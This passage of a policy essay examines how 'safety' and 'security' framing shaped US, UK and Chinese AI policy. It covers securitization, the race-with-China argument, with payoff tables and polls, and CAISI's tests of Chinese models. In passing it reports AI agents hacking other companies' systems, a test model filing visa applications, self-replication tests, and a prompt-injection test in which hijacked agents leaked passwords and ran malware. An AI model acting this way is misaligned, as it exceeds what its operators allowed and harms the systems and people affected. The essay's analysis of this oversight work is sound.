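The gap on human control is less clear. The mandate introduces its list of demonstrable risks with "such as", so CAISI can add others. A test in which a model ignores an instruction to stop is also demonstrable, since anyone with access can repeat it. The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior", which is close to what loss-of-control researchers look for, but only in connection with adversaries' systems. Its introduction refers more generally to finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". CAISI could therefore test an American model for hidden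 disobedience, but the mandate does not require it to.

In Britain the change was narrower. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute's new name better reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The government also said the institute would no longer focus on bias or disinformation. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that this left a range of harms unaddressed, including some the government had promised to tackle.

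Yet Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", Computer Weekly reported. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, according to DIGIT. Both statements can be true if the institute had done little work on bias, in which case Britain mainly gave up a commitment to such work rather than an existing programme.

### Did work on loss of control stop?

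The British institute continued its safety research after the renaming. In April 2025, two months later, it published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can obtain money and computing power, copy themselves and keep running. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which offered more than £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Neither subject is among the examples in Kyle's letter, so anyone relying on it would have misjudged the institute's work.

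The American record is thinner. The AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI take part in research into how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them robust. This put human control back in an official plan a month after Lutnick had left it out of the mandate. But CAISI's best-known publications evaluate Chinese models, and they give little idea of how much work it does on American models that disobey. The security testing group formed in 2024 survived, and by May 2026 it included more than ten agencies.

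### Securitization and the case for and against the label

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, which justifies exceptional measures and shortens debate. In the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in *Security* (1998), a speaker claims that something, such as the state, is under threat and asks an audience to accept measures outside normal politics. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, because it concerns how people come to treat an issue as an emergency.

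By that definition, the changes of 2025 were mild. Lutnick declared no emergency, and CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. He also objected to securitization, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though in the same statement he promised to keep AI systems secure by "our national security standards".

A defender of the new label can argue that it allowed technical testing to continue under a hostile government. In February 2025 Fortune was discussing whether the American institute might be gutted. Four months later the institute had a new name and a list of duties, and it continued to test models. If the word "safety" had come to stand for Biden's policies, removing it let Republicans keep the testers without appearing to keep the policies.

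It is plausible that the new name saved the US institute from cuts, but this is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened under the old one. Industry lobbying or Lutnick's own opinion of NIST, which he had praised at his confirmation hearing, may have saved it instead. Britain is a partial check, because the Labour government there renamed its institute despite having no quarrel with it. Officials can therefore prefer the word "security" even when they are not trying to protect an institute from cuts.

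In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that appeals to national security weaken the standards they borrow. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power. Starr held that engineers should estimate a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

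Starr developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why competition with China should excuse AI companies from similar limits. They accuse AI developers and safety organisations of using an alleged arms race and speculative "existential" risks to set their own limits. They also say these groups have taken terms such as "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) from established engineering and loosened their meaning. They predict that armed forces will adopt unreliable AI as a result and that rivals will exploit its weaknesses, so a policy defended as necessary for national security would harm national security.

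They criticize more than the official change of vocabulary, because they think the AI safety movement had already stripped the word "safety" of its engineering meaning. They would probably not mind much if there were fewer tests for loss of control. The timing is also evidence against blaming the new label for weaker American rules. Biden's executive order had placed mandatory requirements on developers, and Trump revoked them before either institute changed its name.

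A better test of their argument is whether governments that talk about security also set public limits on acceptable harm. American policy in 2026 offers two cases.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that changed the Trump administration's mind about government involvement. Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May, then signed an order less than two weeks later, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), while the signed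 version asked for up to 30.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a three-step review. First, officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. One clause specifies that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licences.

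The order does not contain the word "safety". It also does not mention biological or chemical weapons, although CAISI's mandate names both. The order would not cover a model that constantly ignored instructions unless the model was also good at cyberattacks.

Commentators disagreed about how new the review was. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) stressed its resemblance to Biden's requirement, though Biden's was mandatory. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, but Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI for security testing. This supports the view that the security label preserved testing,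 because the government already had experienced testers when it decided it needed them.

The order also supports part of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint. Its threshold determines which models qualify for review. It doesn't limit how much danger is acceptable, so a developer could exceed it by any margin and still release the model. An intelligence agency sets the threshold in secret, whereas Starr wanted society to decide in the open. The secrecy is defensible because a published test could teach attackers what to try, but it means outsiders must take the results on trust.

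### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the government used a far stronger power when Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented and explained that the letter covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

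Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that Lutnick feared misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic gave a more technical explanation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The company said the concern was reported ways of getting round the models' safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, because a foreign spy would need to get round the safeguards to misuse the models.

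The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). Anthropic had added safeguards first, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

This episode fits the definition of securitization much better than the renamings do. Officials named hostile states as the threat, acted against one company without a public hearing and did not publish their order. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) notes that they had to use export law because the United States had no safety law specific to AI. Debate was short because there was no established procedure for it.

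The ban also complicates the claim that security language lowers standards. Officials demanded more safeguards and got them in 18 days. But they announced no general rule for how well a model must resist such tricks, so other developers could not tell how to avoid a similar letter.

### "Super Intelligence" and the return of "safety"

The ban did not make Trump more receptive to warnings in general. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, he called it a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) describes two posts from 19 September. In one, Trump asked followers to rename artificial intelligence "Superior", "Extreme" or "Supreme" Intelligence. In the other, he listed the campaign against AI among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left Dumocrats". The second post plainly presented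 the campaign as a Democratic cause, although Stan cites a poll in which 47 per cent of Republicans also opposed building data centres for AI.

On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which had not been one of the three options. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the new official term refers broadly to AI. Readers of a government warning about "super intelligence" may now have to work out whether it concerns a chatbot or a machine that could outwit everyone.

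The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. The companies promised to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems worked as designers intended. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". These promises are about loss of control, though the quoted wording does not use that phrase.

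Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and began a 120-day work programme. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it commissioned a study of three kinds of risk: the familiar subjects of cybersecurity and biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

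In December the White House published deadlines for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

| Document | Words for AI acting against its makers' intentions |
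|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Evasion of human control |
| CAISI's mandate, June 2025 | None, apart from covert behaviour in rivals' systems |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Research on control |
| Cybersecurity order, June 2026 | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Entering systems "in unintended ways" |
| Risk study commissioned by the task force, October 2026 | "Model control and accountability" |
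| Accord deadlines, December 2026 | "Model safety" |

Loss of control was therefore never absent from American policy for long, but the terms for it kept changing. Someone who searched official documents only for "AI safety" would have missed much of this policy and might have concluded that the government had lost interest.

### Whether cyber findings moved officials

For more than a year, the Trump administration resisted proposals that it thought might hold back AI, but it changed course within two months of Mythos. Republicans in Congress accepted the finding too. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) wrote in a summary, much as a campaign group might, that AI models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human input.

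The security label may have helped, but cyber findings are also much easier to check than claims that a model might one day escape control. A company that receives a report of a flaw in its software can check whether the flaw exists without having to trust the AI developer that found it. The remedy was also easier to accept. Much of the June order was about repairing government systems, sharing fixes and prosecuting criminals, which Republicans can support without supporting regulation of AI companies. Solution aversion would predict that people doubt a problem less when they find its remedy acceptable.

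Biological and cyber risk are both labelled as security risks, and CAISI's mandate names both, but only cyber capability can bring a model under the June order. If officials were responding only to the label, the order would probably cover both. The evidence more likely explains the difference, since a working cyberattack is easier to demonstrate than a model's contribution to a weapon that nobody has built. However, this inference rests on a single sequence of events, and officials were also responding to public worry and an approaching election.

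*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration divided over AI oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight, including voluntary Commerce Department reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, worried that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Both camps belong to the same party and had access to the same cyber findings, so they probably disagreed more about remedies than about facts.

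By October officials were also reacting to AI behaviour outside the usual list of security concerns. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes. They also planned a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early, but according to a White House account, their first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

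## The argument from the race with China

Politicians can accept that an AI model is dangerous and still refuse to slow its development if they fear a rival more. The race argument is that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would otherwise overtake it. Trump used it on 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

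Politicians in both parties make this argument. In his farewell address, Biden warned of new threats from AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development (quoted in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is one of the argument's most thorough critics. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules because it believes speed will make it more secure. Some American readers may discount his criticism because he works in China, but much of his evidence comes from American and British sources that they can check.

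### The four premises

The race argument depends on the assumptions that leadership in AI determines national power, that China will not slow down, that safety rules delay development, and that losing the race is worse than the risks of haste.

The case for the first premise is that an early lead in AI could grow. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, and American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. If AI systems also speed up AI research, the country with the best systems could pull further ahead, and its advantage would extend to spying, cyberattacks and military planning.

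Abiri objects that leads in AI don't last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. But the Chatbot Arena figures are nearly two years old and measure which answers people prefer. A country with ten times the computing capacity can run far more copies of an equally good model, which may matter more in a conflict.

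The case for haste is also weaker if a follower can close the gap within months, because a country that loses its lead through caution can probably regain it within months too. The case then depends on a few months' lead being enough to do something irreversible.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, stated the second premise bluntly in January 2025. He wrote that Biden's order on AI had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." Even Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values.

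Abiri replies that China already slows its own companies. It has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and Baidu waited about six months for approval of its ERNIE chatbot. However, these rules serve political control as much as safety, so they are weak evidence that China would hold back a militarily useful model. Sacks's remark is also narrower than the premise. China might ignore a limit that the United States adopted alone and still accept one that bound both countries.

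The third premise is that rules hold back AI developers. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws could weaken competitiveness and national security. OpenAI would benefit from fewer state laws, so there is good reason to check its claim, but compliance does take staff and time.

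Abiri answers that good rules can speed up development. After Congress reformed American drug approval, the median review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent by letting companies test new products under supervision. But these examples compare better regulation with worse, while the race argument is about regulation versus none. If leads last only months, ten months is a long delay, and so is Baidu's six-month wait. The length of the delay depends on the rule, and requiring a lab to publish tests it has already run would barely delay it.

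For the fourth premise, OpenAI has warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Defenders of the argument fear that an authoritarian government with the best AI could spread surveillance and censorship and make them permanent. They consider this worse than an accident, which a country can recover from.

Abiri thinks a sufficiently advanced system that escaped control might be impossible to recall or repair, and would threaten its makers as much as their rivals. A rival could also steal a dangerous model from the country that built it first, so rushing could strengthen the rival it was meant to defeat. Each side claims that only the other's worst case is recoverable. Neither worst case has happened, so the evidence cannot settle which side is right.

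### How a danger becomes a reason for speed

Suppose testers show that a new model can hack into banks, and two people believe them. One concludes that the company should not release the model. The other concludes that China will soon have such a model, so American banks need the best AI first, to find and fix their weaknesses. As Abiri describes the second position, the dangers of advanced AI are the reason speed is essential.

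The race argument therefore differs from political coding, because the two people disagree only about what to do. More tests of the same model would not resolve that disagreement, but evidence about China's plans might, as might evidence that inspectors could detect a secret training programme.

The argument works much better for some findings than for others. Proof that a model can carry out cyberattacks also shows that it would be useful to a rival. Proof that a model does not follow its operators' instructions, like the invented 8-in-100 result, suggests that whoever builds it will gain less from it, since an army cannot rely on a weapon it cannot control. A politician who responds to this second finding by citing the race with China has not answered it.

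Politicians also mix the race argument with denial. In the same remarks in September, Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", a claim that can be tested against evidence about AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that safety measures were needed so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. More proof of danger would do little to change his position, because he had already accepted the danger.

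### When racing is the best reply

A table with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. The United States and China each choose to be careful or to race. If both make the same choice, neither gains a lead and each gets 10 points. If only one races, it gets 14 and the other gets 2. Each country that races also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident in which each country would lose 30 points, so it lowers both countries' scores by an average of 3 points each. Each cell lists the American result first.

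| Accident risk of 10% per racer | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| United States races | 11, −1 | 4, 4 |

The United States does better by racing whether China is careful (11 against 10) or races (4 against −1). The same holds for China, so both race and each gets 4, although each would get 10 if both were careful.

Now suppose that researchers find the accident risk to be 20 percentage points per racer, which doubles the average cost.

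| Accident risk of 20% per racer | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 10, 10 | −4, 8 |
| United States races | 8, −4 | −2, −2 |

The best reply is now to copy the other side. Care is better if China is careful (10 against 8), but racing is still better if China races (−2 against −4). With these payoffs, racing is best whatever the other side does if the risk per racer is below about 13 per cent, and care is best whatever the other side does if the risk is above about 27 per cent. Evidence can therefore greatly change people's estimates of the risk without changing what either government should do. If it raised the estimate from 2 to 10 per cent, both would still race.

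A finding about a model's power works in the opposite direction, because evidence that a model is dangerous can give a country a reason to build it first. Suppose a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks convinces both governments that a lead is worth 18 points instead of 14, and that falling behind is worth −2 instead of 2. Even with an accident risk of 20 per cent, a country that races alone now gets 12, which is more than the 10 it would get by being careful. Racing is again the better choice whatever the other country does.

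An agreement to be careful would give each country 10 points, but in the first table either could gain a point by cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to race as well, the cheat gets 4 points instead of 11. Cheating then lowers a country's expected score once inspectors catch more than one breach in seven. If a country racing alone would get 30 points and its rival −20, before subtracting points for accidents, inspectors would have to catch about three in four. People who think that AI leadership decides everything therefore have good reason to demand much stricter inspection than people who think leads fade quickly.

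The model treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once. Real governments can cooperate more easily than this because they can start with small limits, watch what the other does and respond. But they also have to control companies that are racing each other, which makes cooperation harder.

### Whether anyone could check an agreement

AI development is hard to inspect. Abiri points out that it takes place inside commercial data centres, and that a thief or a cheating government can copy a finished model like any other file. He still favours early limits that countries can verify, because he expects fewer chances to agree on them as competition grows.

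After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The talks had not yet taken place on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

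The agreement is evidence against the idea that China will not cooperate on AI risk at all, but it is little help in judging whether China would slow down. A country can learn about the other's accident through a warning channel, but it cannot learn whether the other is racing, in the table's terms.

### What voters choose when China is in the question

Americans usually prefer safety to speed, but the size of the majority depends on the tradeoff in the question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that had voters choose between careful and rapid development. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes a Change Research poll that asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's account of its own poll. The table gives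 each choice as these reports describe it, and adds the September survey *Trump and AI*, which did not mention China.

| Poll | The safer choice | What stood against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety | Innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage potential risks to the United States | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
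| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI | Potentially ceding the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Potentially falling behind | Split |

Fox News described a benefit of each option but no drawbacks, so a voter could choose the careful approach and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway. Change Research mentioned the risk to that lead, and most voters still wanted stricter rules. Among Republicans, more supported them than opposed them. But "stricter rules" may sound like an ordinary duty of government, and the word "potentially" lets people hope that the United States will keep its lead. Politico asked people whether they would accept slowing down itself, and found no majority in favor.

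Politico published its poll on 16 September, the day interviews for *Trump and AI* ended, so news events probably explain little of the difference between those two results. Differences between the samples may explain some of it.

In the Politico Poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over falling behind China. Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first. A "real possibility" can mean 1 per cent or 50, and the payoff tables show that a person who thinks the risk is low can prefer racing without contradicting themselves. Others may think that China would build the same systems anyway, so an American slowdown would leave the risk unchanged. Pollsters can't separate these reasons unless they ask how large people think the risk is and what they expect China to do.

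Polls that don't make people choose between American leadership in AI and stricter rules find support for both. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for American leadership in a survey of 2,000 Americans. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep the lead and slow China's progress, and that most also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. Ortutay and Sanders report that when the AP-NORC poll had people rate the government's goals one at a time, slightly under half called competing with China highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control.

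Questions about keeping the lead are also based on the assumption that the United States is ahead. More than a third of Americans think China is already the world leader in AI, according to a Pew survey that Seth and Quaggin describe in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. Warnings about ceding the lead may not worry these Americans, or may make them want to hurry.

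As the reports describe them, none of these questions asked about a slowdown that China would join. A better survey would tell a random half of its respondents that the United States would slow down alone, and the other half that both countries would slow down under inspection. If support were much higher in the second group, concern about China's behaviour would explain much of the resistance, and doubts about the danger would explain less.

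### Fear of AI and support for military AI

If people can see AI's dangers as a reason to develop it faster, those who fear AI might also support using it in war. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, found this pattern, although they had expected the opposite. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's benefits to society and four of its risks: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

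Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that people who saw more risk would be less favourable to military AI. Instead, after accounting for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and several other factors, they found that each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 of a point more support (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.12). The effect is small. Someone at the top of the risk scale would be about 0.6 of a point more favourable than a similar person at the bottom, compared with 2.7 points for perceived benefits. But the link between risk and support held even for the fully autonomous weapon, the least popular use in every country.

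Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may follow the logic of the race argument. These people worry about AI because it is powerful, expect other states to build military AI, and conclude that their own army would be vulnerable without it. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel less safe. Alternatively, people who rate the risks highly may simply think AI is important, for good and ill, and so be more inclined to see a use for it anywhere.

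Other results from the survey only partly fit the security dilemma. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more favourable to military AI, as one would expect if they feared a rival. But distrust of China made no clear difference in any country, including the United States and Taiwan. People with more confidence in the international order were also more favourable, the opposite of what one would expect if support came from fear of a lawless world.

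Another possible explanation is that some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question, which would make perceived risk, perceived benefit and support for military AI rise together. Because everyone answered all the questions once and at the same time, the survey cannot show which explanation is right, or whether fear of AI causes support for military AI.

Outside the military setting, by contrast, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. The study covered seven countries, including China, Britain and the United States. In an experiment that varied the features of proposed rules, people on average favoured safety over innovation, and international over national regulation.

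The two studies are compatible, because a person can want both strict rules for companies and a well-armed military. People may think of companies when asked about regulation and of enemies when asked about weapons. Researchers could test this by describing the same dangerous AI system to all participants, telling a random half that a rival country was building one too, and asking everyone whether their own country should stop.

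## Chinese and European readings of AI risk evidence

Officials in China and Europe recognise most of the AI dangers that worry American researchers, including loss of control. However, they classify these dangers differently and often suspect a rival government's motives for reporting them.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Speakers narrow it by adding another word, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) or *guojia anquan* (national security). The German word *Sicherheit* works similarly. The Chinese term for AI safety can therefore cover both the risk that a model ignores its operators and the risk that a hacker or hostile state misuses it.

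The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators into English have to choose. In a technical paper the examples usually make the meaning clear, but diplomats tend to leave examples out of joint statements. Suppose Washington and Beijing promised to cooperate on AI *anquan*. Americans might expect joint research on controlling AI models if the English text used "safety", but worry about sharing cyber secrets with a rival if it used "security". Both governments could sign in good faith and later disagree about what they had promised. A statement can avoid this problem by naming the specific danger, as when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

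Meaning also gets lost in translation from English to Chinese. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the usual Chinese translation of the name stayed the same, so a Chinese reader could easily have missed the change.

*Anquan* also covers political content. In February 2024 China's standards committee for cybersecurity issued guidance for generative AI services that lists 31 *anquan* risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A Chinese company can therefore truthfully report safety testing that partly checked whether its model censors political content. CAISI counts repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives as a failing, so a model that repeated the party's account of a protest could pass a Chinese test and fail an American one.

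### Development and security in Chinese documents

The same committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed models or data, from risks in how people use it. It includes in the second group the risk that AI might one day escape human control. The second version, published in September 2025, added wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Three months earlier, CAISI's mandate had not included loss of control among its examples. But the framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow.

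Official Chinese documents usually pair security with development. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. The Chinese plan calls for risk assessment and shared safety standards, alongside new computing infrastructure and help for developing countries. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 put both aims into a single article, which provides for support for AI research and closer monitoring of risks. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) lists the hopes China expressed at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. They lean towards development: AI should serve every industry, reflect humanity's common values and help poorer countries catch up.

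China's counterpart to the British and American institutes has the same two aims, safety and development. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, while its Chinese name puts development first. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes its founders as well-connected policy entrepreneurs, some of whom seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. It also judges that safety had become a possible policy priority in China, but ranked below economic growth.

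These documents show what Chinese officials are willing to discuss, but are much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies do. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for fewer than 4 per cent of the Chinese models it checked.

### Suspicions of containment and delay

Many Chinese commentators think Western governments call Chinese AI dangerous to hold back a competitor. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative made a more diplomatic version of this argument, opposing "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development.

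Huxiu carried a blunter version when it republished a translation from the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*. The translated report, by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers the national security risks of Chinese AI. The editors put "security threats" in quotation marks and told readers that such claims ultimately serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. They also warned that the report did not represent objective fact.

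Yet the headline presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts. According to the Chinese summary, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6 per cent. An American official may see that result as a biological danger, while a Chinese reader may see it as a national achievement.

The suspicion has some basis, since CNAS wanted the government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and to coordinate with allies against the spread of Chinese models. American export controls are also meant to slow Chinese AI. But none of this affects whether the virology score is right.

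American sceptics, in turn, suspect that Beijing talks about safety to buy time. Chinese companies trail American ones, so a joint slowdown would help them catch up, and safety talks give Beijing a chance to ask for more advanced chips. When the two governments first held formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

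The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sees a similar strategy in Chinese open-weight models. Its joint report calls their release a deliberate, state-backed effort to make other countries dependent on China, and compares the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later paid to remove.

Both suspicions are hard to disprove because they fit almost any behaviour. A sceptic can call a safety framework a delaying tactic if Beijing publishes one, and call Beijing reckless if it doesn't. Actions that put a government at a disadvantage are better evidence of its motives. A Chinese offer to open its data centres to inspectors would be hard to explain as a trick to slow the United States, and American testers would be harder to accuse of containment if they published results that favoured Chinese companies.

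### What CAISI tested

Readers can check the charge of containment against CAISI's public evaluations of Chinese models. In the first, in September 2025, testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), according to NIST. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI (CAISI 2025), and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026). In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.

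| Chinese model | Main American comparison | A result against it | A result in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Agents followed planted malicious instructions 12 times as often | Downloads rose nearly 1,000% from January 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese | Beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8% |
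| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Never refused to help with 10 attack-writing tasks | No publicly known attack hijacked it |
| Kimi K3 | The strongest American models at cyberattack | Its safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks | More capable than GLM-5.2 |

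The first evaluation was the harshest. Its hijacking test gave an AI agent an ordinary job but hid malicious instructions in the material the agent had to read. In simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. The 12-to-1 ratio comes from the most secure of the three models, but the announcement does not give the underlying rates. They could be 60 per cent and 5 per cent, or 1.2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the risk to a business would be very different in each case.

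American readers quickly treated the tests as a score in a contest. Lutnick said "American AI dominates". *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, described a matchup that the United States appeared to be winning for now. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted the reaction that the tests confirmed "what people have long warned".

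The later results are more mixed. In 2025 the American model GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. By May 2026 the cost advantage had mostly moved to DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than its American rival, depending on the task. CAISI reported this change, which it probably would have avoided doing if it always favoured American products.

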